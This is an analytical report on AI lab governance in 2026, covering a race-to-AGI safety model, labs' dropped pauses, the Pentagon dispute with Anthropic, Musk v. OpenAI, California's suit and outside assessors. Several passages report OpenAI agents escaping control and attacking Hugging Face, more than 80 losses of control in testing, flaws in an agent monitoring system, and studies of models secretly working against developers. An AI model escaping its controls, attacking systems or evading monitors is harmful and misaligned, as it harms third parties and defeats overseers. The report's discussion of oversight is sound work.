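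The frontier argument can justify one risky release after another, just as it could justify one concession to OpenAI's investors after another. Suppose a lab's managers accept a 2% chance of disaster with each new model because they think falling behind would be worse. After ten models, the chance of at least one disaster is about 18%, although nobody proposed an 18% risk. Directors who judge each release separately will miss this, so they also need to ask for the cumulative risk.

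A careful lab is also one more competitor. Amodei accepts that being ahead "accelerates the field". In thezvi's view, Anthropic pushes other labs to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety practices, which is a bad trade if even the best practices are inadequate. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues more generally that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so anyone who expects to gain from it is probably overestimating the gain.

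### How a rival limits the leader's safety

The danger a competitor adds depends on how close it is and how badly it wants to win. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) uses a simple model of teams racing to create the first powerful AI. Each team has a fixed capability c and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

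The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team gets a payoff of 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 if anyone causes a disaster, where e measures how much the team minds losing. A team with an e of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an e of 1 thinks a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

Take two labs that know each other's capability, with the leader ahead by D. If the leader chooses a safety level s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − D. The follower would then win safely with a probability of almost s − D, which is also its expected payoff. If it stays behind instead, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the follower can expect s(1 − e). The follower has no reason to overtake as long as

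s(1 − e) ≥ s − D, which simplifies to s ≤ D/e.

When the lead D is smaller than e, D/e is the highest level of safety the leader can choose without falling behind. With a lead larger than e, it can take every precaution.

If D is 0.2 and e is 0.5, the leader's safety is 0.4 and the risk of disaster is 60%. If the leader raised its safety to 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4. Winning would then be worth almost 0.4 to the follower, while staying behind would be worth only 0.3, so both labs would keep cutting precautions until the leader was back at 0.4. Doubling the lead, D, to 0.4 raises the leader's safety to 0.8 and reduces the risk to 20%.

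This result supports part of the frontier argument, because a lab with a long lead can be careful and still stay ahead. But a lab that is only just ahead has to take nearly as many risks as the rival behind it.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that extra teams usually add danger, because the top two are then likely to be closer in capability. If capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, everyone knows them and every e is 1, their formula gives an average risk of 67% for two teams and 83% for five. Knowing these capabilities can add danger too, since the average risk for two teams would be 50% if neither knew its own capability or its rival's. Frontier labs publish test scores for their new models, so each has a fair idea of how close its rivals are.

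#### When the labs mind losing to different degrees

Armstrong and colleagues gave every team the same e and left differences between teams for later work. The calculations below extend their model and do not appear in their paper.

The limit of D/e depends only on the follower's decision whether to overtake, so only the follower's e matters. If the leading lab's board appointed a chief executive who hardly minded losing, and the lab's own e fell from 0.5 to 0.1, the follower would be as tempted to overtake as before and the risk would stay at 60%. The leader would also have no reason to let the follower overtake, because it can win with a safety of 0.4, while the follower would accept a safety of about 0.2 to win. If the follower's e fell to 0.25 instead, the leader could raise its safety to 0.8.

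As long as the leading lab still tries to win, its board therefore can't make this race safer just by choosing a gentler leader. The board would have to lengthen the lab's lead or give its rival less reason to fear losing.

The lab could also withdraw before the others choose their safety levels. A single remaining rival would have nobody left to race and could take every precaution. Now suppose there is a third lab, 0.1 behind the follower, with an e of 0.5. If the leader quits, the two remaining labs are closer together than the first two were, and the risk rises to 80%. If the leader instead merges with the follower and the combined lab keeps the leader's capability, it is 0.3 ahead of its remaining rival and the risk falls to 40%.

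| Situation | Lead over the next lab | The next lab's e | Winner's safety | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The leader doubles its lead | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader minds losing less | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 60% |
| The follower minds losing less | 0.2 | 0.25 | 0.8 | 20% |
| The leader quits, leaving two labs | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 80% |
| The leader merges with the follower, leaving two labs | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 40% |

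#### What the model leaves out

Nobody can measure c, s or e for a real lab, so these percentages are not forecasts. The model also has a single winner, whereas OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all sold frontier models in 2026. A lab that can earn billions in second place has less reason to cut testing than one that expects to lose everything if it doesn't win.

Customers may also pay for safety. A bank might choose the lab whose model is least likely to leak its data. Some precautions would then bring in money that the lab can spend on chips. This works best for faults that customers notice. A bank will pay much less to prevent a disaster that would mostly hurt other people.

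A legal minimum for safety could change the result even more. If every lab had to keep its safety at 0.8 or above, a leader more than 0.2 ahead could take every precaution and still win, because the follower could not cut its own precautions below that level.

*Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that the model is a static game, in which teams choose their level of safety once, and that it assumes a disaster hurts them all equally. Real labs can learn from smaller accidents and change course, as OpenAI did after its agents attacked Hugging Face.

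But fear of a disaster may not restrain labs much. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) presents a newer model in which players race no matter how large the shared disaster would be. A lab that expects its rival to go ahead can't escape the disaster by waiting, and may lose the prize. Frightening each lab's leaders would then achieve little unless they could also trust one another to wait.

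### OpenAI's promise to stop competing

OpenAI's charter once promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, OpenAI would stop competing with it and start helping it. OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project would succeed within two years. This commitment resembles the merger in the three-lab example. The promise to help is essential, because a lab that only stops competing may leave the remaining labs in a closer race.

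The promise in OpenAI's charter was easy to avoid because the company's leaders would have decided for themselves whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to AGI, and they planned to work out the details case by case. OpenAI probably came closest to keeping the promise in November 2023, when its directors considered a merger with Anthropic, though it is unclear whether they had the charter in mind.

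The promise also became harder to keep as OpenAI grew. An investor who had paid billions for OpenAI shares would have objected strongly to the company giving its researchers and chips to Anthropic. Euronews (2026) reported in April that OpenAI's new principles no longer included the promise. Altman had written that month that AGI has a "ring of power" to it, and that the only solution was to share the technology so widely that nobody held the ring. Sharing would make it harder for one lab to dominate the world, but it could also produce more competitors, which makes a race more dangerous.

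### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic made a different promise in September 2023, in the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP). The policy defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In Anthropic's original wording, quoted by PC Gamer, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in such a case.

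Version 3.0 of Anthropic's safety policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the pledge. Anthropic (2026) said that more than two years of experience had taught it much about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, but its main reason for the change was the behaviour of other labs. The company argued that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026). Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that if the company stopped alone, it "wouldn’t actually help anyone" (Fortune, 2026).

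Under its new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy has an appendix on commitments that concern competitors, and the company promised to be open about its risks and to match its rivals' safety efforts.

Anthropic's reasoning fits the race model, in which a leader that is too cautious for the size of its lead loses to a less careful follower. But a pledge to pause is most useful when the race is close, because a lab that is far ahead or has its safeguards ready gives up very little by making one. Anthropic dropped its pledge just as rivals were making it hard to keep.

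Anthropic's defenders can point out that the company had always reserved the right to revise the policy, including when other developers made no similar commitments, so it never promised to be bound permanently. That is a fair answer to the charge that it broke a contract, but a less convincing one to employees or lawmakers who trusted Anthropic partly because of the pledge and may never have read the exceptions.

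Anthropic could have kept a narrower promise, such as pausing for 60 days whatever its rivals did, or for longer if two named rivals accepted the same terms. Either would have given its directors a definite rule to enforce. Fortune judged that the new policy left Anthropic significantly less constrained by its own rules. Anthropic lists three further versions of the policy between early April and late May 2026. Some of the changes may have been minor, but the policy won't restrain the company for long if the company can rewrite it every month.

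### Slowing down together

In June 2026 Anthropic argued that a pause by one company would mostly hand the lead to whoever kept going, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic urges a coordinated, verifiable pause for frontier AI*. A useful pause would need several well-funded labs to agree on what would start and end it and who would oversee it. An OpenAI report published the same week argued that no single lab, company or interest group should decide the pace of AI, and that democratic governments must set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported.

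In September, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) called more urgently for a slowdown. He wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. He was also alarmed by the attack on Hugging Face, and feared that a more capable group of agents could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He thought an extra year or two could now greatly reduce the danger, whereas a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to show most of the behaviour researchers needed to study.

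Amodei proposed that labs let outside evaluators work inside them, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and that governments seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step. The other two would slow development much more, but they needed rivals or governments to take part. Competitors that agree to hold back their products may break competition law, and Amodei said some coordination would need government support. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he wanted companies to work together voluntarily on standards in the meantime.

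#### How rivals and governments replied

Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace the frontier and promised to admit evaluators to OpenAI as well. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's chief executive, also expressed support. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk wrote "Dario is right" but later added that research itself was unlikely to slow, though companies could choose not to release the results. Withholding releases would protect the public from some misuse, but it would not stop an unreleased model from escaping during a test.

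Support from a rival could reduce the pressure to race if it showed that the rival minded losing less than others had feared. But a rival gives up almost nothing by agreeing in public, and Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins". According to Alberto, the Chinese newspaper Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back China's development.

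In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) accepted that commercial competition was dangerous but noted that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. A slowdown that kept every lab in its current position would suit the leader, though the leader would also have the most to lose if its rivals secretly broke a promise to slow down. Anthropic's lead is therefore a reason to have somebody else write the rules, but it does not show that Amodei's warning is insincere.

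#### What Anthropic did by itself

In November, Anthropic delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, to January (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei said the company would use the time to improve the model's security and alignment. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), no incident had prompted the delay, and he was willing to extend it. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks would be half of a three-month lead. Google meanwhile released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, so at least one rival was still releasing models.

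Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using each new model that advances the frontier for research on later models, except for safety work. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, noted that the voluntary wait is much shorter. The gap suggests that Anthropic's leaders think they can stay in the race while waiting about two weeks on their own, or two to three months if their rivals have to wait too.

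Investors did not seem to mind the six-week delay. Anthropic's shares rose about 8% in early trading that day, to $98.85. This is weak evidence, because share prices move for many reasons and such a short delay does little harm to long-term profits. Still, it is some evidence that a listed lab can announce a short delay without frightening its shareholders.

The warning in Anthropic's prospectus about delayed or abandoned opportunities makes it harder for shareholders to complain that the directors misled them, but it does not oblige the directors to delay anything.

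Amodei still thinks that pausing AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but thezvi could not find an explanation of why he expects to notice this in time. Representative Greg Casar and Senator Bernie Sanders want to go much further than Amodei and have a bill to ban AI too powerful for humans to control, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

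### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also lost a powerful customer because its leaders kept to a limit on how Claude could be used. In July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with the US Department of Defense. It then sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance inside the United States. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, and the negotiations failed, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026).

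On 3 March 2026, the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, declared Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The government normally reserves that label for companies tied to foreign adversaries, as Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) noted. The designation allowed the government to bar military contractors from using Anthropic's products, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

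Anthropic could bear to lose the contract, which was worth less than a week of its later payments to SpaceX for computing power. The threat to its other business was more serious, because a large engineering company with a few military contracts might decide that dropping Claude everywhere was easier than proving that nobody had used it on those contracts.

#### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic challenged both designations. On 27 August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one was unlawful and violated the company's right to free speech. She found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. Her permanent injunction still blocks that designation.

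On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law before the court covers the risk that "any person" will compromise a military system, while the law behind Lin's ruling concerns the risk from an "adversary", as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains. The majority therefore held that Anthropic could be a risk without any hostile intent. It also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public statements about AI safety.

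The government's evidence included a case in which Claude refused to answer questions from researchers at one agency. Anthropic had also told the Pentagon that a possible operation would break its terms of use. Officials feared that soldiers could die if a model refused to cooperate during a battle, and the majority found this fear reasonable, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought this law also required malicious intent.

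On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* (Foretek, 2026) reported that the government urged the court on 18 November to refuse. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks a rehearing is likely, because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018. Until then, the Pentagon can keep Anthropic out of its contracts, though contractors have to remove Claude only if a contracting officer tells them to in writing.

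#### Whether the limit was worth its cost

The dispute is good evidence that a frontier lab can refuse a demand from its own government and survive. Anthropic sold its shares to the public while it was designated a supply chain risk, and investors valued it at well over a trillion dollars. The following day Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said on television that the company was "definitely" still a risk. The shares were already falling back towards their offer price that morning, so his remarks may have hurt a little, but they did not endanger the company.

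Refusing two military uses was easier for Anthropic than pausing training would have been, because it could still build its next model as fast as before. It lost revenue but not much of its lead, and some customers and researchers probably admired the decision. A chief executive who held back a model for a year would lose both revenue and the lead, and might lose researchers who wanted to work on something newer.

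The refusal may also have prevented less harm than Anthropic hoped. It could stop the military from using Claude in certain ways, but not from buying another lab's model for the same purpose. According to Freedom Bunker, which cited CNBC, the military even used Claude to support its operations in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. Other labs would have to insist on similar limits to keep AI out of autonomous weapons, and the appeals court's ruling has made that harder because their leaders now know that the Pentagon can exclude a supplier that refuses its terms, even one that means no harm.

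## Checks from outside the company

Anthropic could sue the Pentagon because the Pentagon's decision had harmed it directly. Someone who thinks a lab's directors have abandoned their mission usually has no right to sue. If the directors do nothing, the only people who can step in are some shareholders, government officials, and outside evaluators the lab has agreed to admit.

### Musk v. OpenAI

Elon Musk, who gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, tried to enforce its mission as a donor. He first sued in February 2024 and brought the federal case that August. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had breached a charitable trust, a duty to use money only for a particular public purpose, and unjustly enriched themselves. He accused Microsoft of helping with the breach. Brockman revealed at the trial that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion, according to the Associated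 Press's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026).

Musk asked the court to award $150 billion in damages to charity and to undo OpenAI's for-profit structure, Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*. The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit* put the sum at up to $134 billion. He also wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, which OpenAI's directors failed to do in 2023. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers split the trial into liability and remedies stages and gave the jury only an advisory role, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial* (2026).

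The case never reached the second stage. On 18 May 2026, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, all nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers accepted their finding the same day and dismissed the claims.

#### Why the verdict left the main question open

The jurors had to decide first whether Musk had missed the deadline for suing. If he had, the verdict form required them to skip the question of whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, according to Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续*. Musk would then lose whether or not OpenAI had breached the trust.

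The jurors also never considered Microsoft's part in the alleged breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved badly himself by trying to hire away its staff, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported. The verdict didn't settle whether a donor may bring such a case. The usual view is that only the state can enforce a charitable trust, and California's attorney general had declined to join the suit.

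The dispute over timing was about when Musk should have known about the change. According to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest*, the harm had to have occurred after August 2021, November 2021 or August 2022, depending on the claim. Musk testified that he understood the full extent of the change only in 2022, when Microsoft was preparing to invest $10 billion. OpenAI's lawyers replied that its for-profit subsidiary and Microsoft's first $1 billion investment had been public knowledge since 2019.

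The Philadelphia Inquirer's *OpenAI avoided a costly court loss to Elon Musk* reported Musk's complaint that the judge had given "a free license to loot charities" to anyone who could keep quiet for a few years. The complaint fits OpenAI poorly, because the company had announced its main changes publicly. But legal deadlines do suit cases of sudden theft better than cases of gradual change. A donor who sues over the first small change has little to complain about, and by the time the changes add up, the early ones may be too old to sue over. California's attorney general generally has ten years to bring such a case.

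#### The appeal, and what the trial brought out

Musk promised to appeal but could not do so at once, because he and xAI still had antitrust claims before the same judge. On 19 May he asked her for a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost. By mid-August she had not ruled on this request, and he had not filed a notice of appeal. She had also appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute. xAI did file an appeal that summer, but in a different case, about trade secrets.

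An appeal by Musk would be difficult. Gonzalez Rogers said that "a substantial amount of evidence" supported the finding on timing, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. The law professor Shari Diamond explained in Bloomberg Law's *Rare Advisory Jury May Complicate Musk Appeal* (2026) that the jury's verdict would carry no weight of its own with a higher court, so Musk would have to challenge the judge's conclusions.

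The trial did more to inform the public than to restrain OpenAI. It produced Zico Kolter's testimony about his safety committee and revealed a November 2017 journal entry in which Brockman admitted that the founders could not credibly claim to be committed to a nonprofit if they planned to become a benefit corporation months later. Few outsiders could bring a similar case, because few have both a grievance that a court will hear and Musk's money. Gonzalez Rogers also made clear that she did not want a debate about the dangers of AI. If Musk had won, the court would have ruled on the use of a charity's money, without considering whether OpenAI's models were safe.

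### Shareholders of a public benefit corporation

Shareholders in a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC) can sue over how the directors balance its interests if they hold a large enough stake, individually or together. Anthropic's listing lowered the required stake from 2% of the company to $2 million of stock, or about 24,100 shares at the offer price. A charity worried about AI could quickly buy that many shares and sue if Anthropic then released a model the charity thought dangerous.

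A lawsuit challenging a board's decision to release a model would probably lose. Delaware law protects a director's balancing decision if the director was informed and had no personal stake in it, unless no person of sound judgement would approve the decision. Directors who read a safety report, discussed it for an hour and voted for the release would easily meet that standard. People the model might harm could not sue under this rule, because directors of a public benefit corporation owe them no duty they can enforce.

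A shareholder may gain more by asking for documents. Delaware gives shareholders a right to inspect certain records, including board minutes, if they have a proper purpose such as investigating possible wrongdoing. If the minutes showed that the directors had never discussed an escape by the company's AI agents, the shareholder would have the start of a case like the one against Boeing's directors. A PBC must also report to its shareholders at least every two years on how it has promoted its public benefit, but it can write the report itself unless its charter or bylaws require an outside certificate.

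### Attorneys general

A state attorney general can act without owning shares and can demand evidence before filing a suit. OpenAI's nonprofit is a Delaware charity headquartered in California, so both states could review its restructuring. In September 2025, after reports linked ChatGPT to several deaths, the two attorneys general told OpenAI that safe deployment was "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they would enforce it, according to Newsmax's *AGs Warn OpenAI After Reports of Chatbot-Linked Deaths* (2025). OpenAI's board chairman, Bret Taylor, replied that the company was fully committed to addressing their concerns.

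The state attorneys general had the most influence before they agreed to OpenAI's new structure. More than fifty organisations had asked California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to halt the conversion and protect charitable assets worth up to $300 billion, as the San Francisco Foundation's *Calling on California Attorney General to protect OpenAI charitable assets* explains. He let it proceed with conditions instead. In May 2026 a coalition of similar size asked him to revisit the deal because of evidence from the Musk trial, according to Economic Security Project's *EyesOnOpenAI Coalition* (2026). By then OpenAI had issued its new shares, and undoing that would have been much harder than blocking the conversion beforehand.

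#### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta opened an investigation into the Hugging Face attack around the start of September and sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reported that he called the attack "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment. OpenAI had told his office that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing.

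Bonta alleged that OpenAI had broken California's unfair competition law, partly by misleading the public about its safety practices, and that its testing was a public nuisance. These laws would also apply to a company with no charitable mission, so he could bring a similar case against Anthropic, Meta or xAI. The charity powers he used in 2025 work only against OpenAI, because no nonprofit controls the other labs.

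California is seeking an order changing OpenAI's practices, the surrender of any profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. If a court counted each of the 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalties would total $400,000, a negligible sum for OpenAI. The court might count many more violations, but an order on how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than any likely fine.

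OpenAI replied that Bonta had singled it out over a problem every major lab has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has yet ruled on the allegations.

The case also shows the office's practical limits. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and his office complained that OpenAI still hadn't answered its detailed questions. California also has a financial interest in AI companies. They attracted $366 billion of venture capital to the state in 2026, half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, and this helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus. Bonta sued anyway, but he might hesitate to seek an order halting OpenAI's development.

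### What the statutes require

California, New York and the European Union have passed laws that govern how AI labs operate internally, whether or not anyone sues. The main duties in the two state laws apply to developers that make very large models and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The European duties described below apply to developers of the most capable general-purpose models, whatever their revenue.

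| Law | In force | Main duties inside the company | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Since 1 January 2026 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents; give staff an anonymous way to report dangers | $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
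| EU AI Act | Duties since 2 August 2025; fines since 2 August 2026 | Test models, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft, report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 requires a lab to describe the internal governance that makes sure its staff follow the framework. It doesn't require a safety committee or an independent director, and it leaves the lab to decide what the framework promises. A lab that promised to test every new model for six weeks would break the law by testing for two, but one that promised to test "appropriately" probably would not. The law therefore makes promises more reliable but gives labs a reason to promise less. A lab can also change its framework, although it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

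California's lawmakers also struggled to predict which incidents would matter. A lab must report losing control of a model if this causes death or injury. It must also report a model that deceives the lab to escape its controls, if this happens outside a test designed to produce such behaviour and shows that the danger of a catastrophe has materially increased. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody and began during a test, so OpenAI could have argued that it did not have to report it.

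Fines are a stronger threat in Europe. A lab with $50 billion in yearly revenue could owe $1.5 billion, and the European Commission can also order it to withdraw a model from the market. Most of the leading labs have signed a voluntary code that sets out one way to comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories agree to assign responsibility for serious risks to named people, including members of the body that supervises management. They also agree to get outside evaluations before a release, with some exceptions, and must send a first report on a serious cybersecurity breach within five days.

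Neither SB 53 nor the EU act requires labs to have an independent firm audit their safety every year. Two California bills introduced in 2025 were meant to prepare for such audits. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors enrol with the state and let people report auditors' misconduct. In its original form, SB 813 would have had the attorney general approve private bodies to certify AI developers, and would have given certified developers some protection in lawsuits over injuries. Private certifiers could hire specialists faster than a government could, but if labs chose and paid their own certifiers, the most lenient ones might get the most business.

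The state laws may not last in their present form, because federal officials have considered overriding them. In December 2025, California Attorney General Bonta joined 23 other attorneys general in opposing a Federal Communications Commission (FCC) inquiry into preempting state AI laws (California Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*, 2025).

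#### Employees who report a danger

SB 53 most clearly protects employees who assess or manage the risk of serious incidents. A lab may not punish them for telling the attorney general, federal authorities or a manager that the lab's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public through a catastrophic risk, or that it has broken the law. Employees are protected even if they are wrong, as long as they have reasonable grounds for their belief.

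Large labs must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. An employee who files a report gets monthly updates on the investigation, and the lab must tell its officers and directors about the reports at least every quarter, except for any officer or director a report accuses. OpenAI's directors had nothing like this in 2022, when they learned of the test in India only by luck.

The protection does not clearly cover a pre-training researcher such as Jacob Coxon, whose job was not to manage these risks, though general whistleblower laws may help someone in his position. It is also much weaker for someone who takes concerns to a journalist or an outside evaluator. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who had worked closely with the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the stated reason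 was some form of inappropriate information sharing during an outside collaboration. Whether or not OpenAI was right, the researchers' colleagues now have a reason to be careful about what they tell an evaluator.

The EU's general whistleblower rules have covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. These rules will help a lab's staff in Dublin or Paris more than its researchers in San Francisco, who do most of the work the act is meant to control.

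### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an outside auditor and make a board committee responsible for overseeing safety. NDTV Profit reported that Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court.

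Following the accord would require the most change at companies whose boards do the least. OpenAI and Anthropic already had safety committees, while a committee at SpaceX, which owns xAI, would consist of directors serving under a chairman they cannot remove. An auditor could still help there by publishing what the committee had failed to do, if the company allowed it. A company that ignores the accord risks embarrassment and perhaps President Trump's displeasure. But Trump had rejected a slowdown only weeks earlier, so the companies have little reason to expect him to punish them for moving too fast.

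### Assessors inside OpenAI

OpenAI has cited the accord as one reason for admitting outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. OpenAI had made a stronger promise earlier, when Altman matched Anthropic's September pledge to give evaluators access like an employee's.

OpenAI had already tried the idea on a small scale. From 21 July to 11 August, METR and another safety nonprofit, Redwood Research, each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's AI agents. The researchers read internal code and spoke to some staff, but they were always escorted and worked on computers that stayed in the building. They found several serious weaknesses. OpenAI said it had repaired them, but the researchers had not checked the repairs. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported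 that OpenAI received a 61-page report and the public got a broad summary. The evaluators could not disclose on their own what OpenAI had removed from the summary.

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

| Assessor | What it examines | Known limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months |
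| METR | Bad behaviour by the model in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Narrower than METR had proposed; a second study awaits agreement |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | About six weeks; no public results on models used only inside OpenAI |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

#### What Apollo may see and publish

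Apollo's terms with OpenAI are the best known. Apollo can study relevant code, training data, and records of the model's reasoning and rewards, and can question versions of a model saved during training. OpenAI may withhold material that is technically impractical or unsafe to share, or that would expose its intellectual property, but not material that just looks bad, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*.

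Apollo may have substantive conversations only with employees OpenAI has approved, although it can suggest others. If anyone else approaches Apollo's researchers, they must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. None of the four assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the AI safety group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

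Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, and Apollo can then explain how this affects what readers can judge. Suppose an approved engineer tells Apollo that staff ignored a monitoring alarm for a week. Apollo can publish this only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo finds independent proof, for example in the logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can disclose the refusal, which would tell readers that something was missing but not what it was.

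OpenAI says that no standards for this kind of work exist yet and that it expects to give assessors more access over time. It also has a good reason for some of the limits, because an assessor may later work with a competitor such as Anthropic, and AI companies worry that their secrets could leak this way.

#### The dispute in December

Within three weeks, OpenAI and Apollo were publicly disputing the arrangement. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said that OpenAI was not giving the access it had promised and had interpreted Apollo's whole scope as covering only part of one model's training. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, replied that Meinke had misrepresented the planned access. He said the assessors had access to the company's largest training run so far, its transcripts and monitors, and contact with staff, and that Apollo could ask for more. Infobae's *OpenAI y Apollo Research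 en disputa por el alcance de la auditoría* (2026) reported that neither man named a specific request that OpenAI had refused, so outsiders cannot tell who is right.

Nightingale expects Apollo to report that it could not reach a conclusion. The public would still learn something from that, because OpenAI would have to explain why a willing expert with six people and four months could not confirm its claims. But Apollo had to argue its case on social media while negotiating, apparently without a neutral person to decide the question quickly.

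Apollo also has little bargaining power. If OpenAI dislikes an agreement, it can let a four-month project end and invite another assessor. The assessors know this, and some have other interests at stake. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. An assessor that might one day sell itself to the company it examines is less independent than a nonprofit such as METR.

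Anthropic made the more ambitious promise first, but METR could not publish the results of its work there, so Anthropic has not yet shown that its assessors can inform the public any better. Managers at both companies still decide much of what outsiders learn.

### Outside rules and inside knowledge

Supporters of binding rules can point to how easily labs change their own. Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause when the race became close, and OpenAI was still rewriting its framework while it decided whether Astra was safe to release. A chief executive facing a release deadline can persuade a committee to reinterpret a policy within days, but can't get a statute amended that quickly. A law can also bind every lab at once, so a company could no longer argue that being careful would only make it fall behind.

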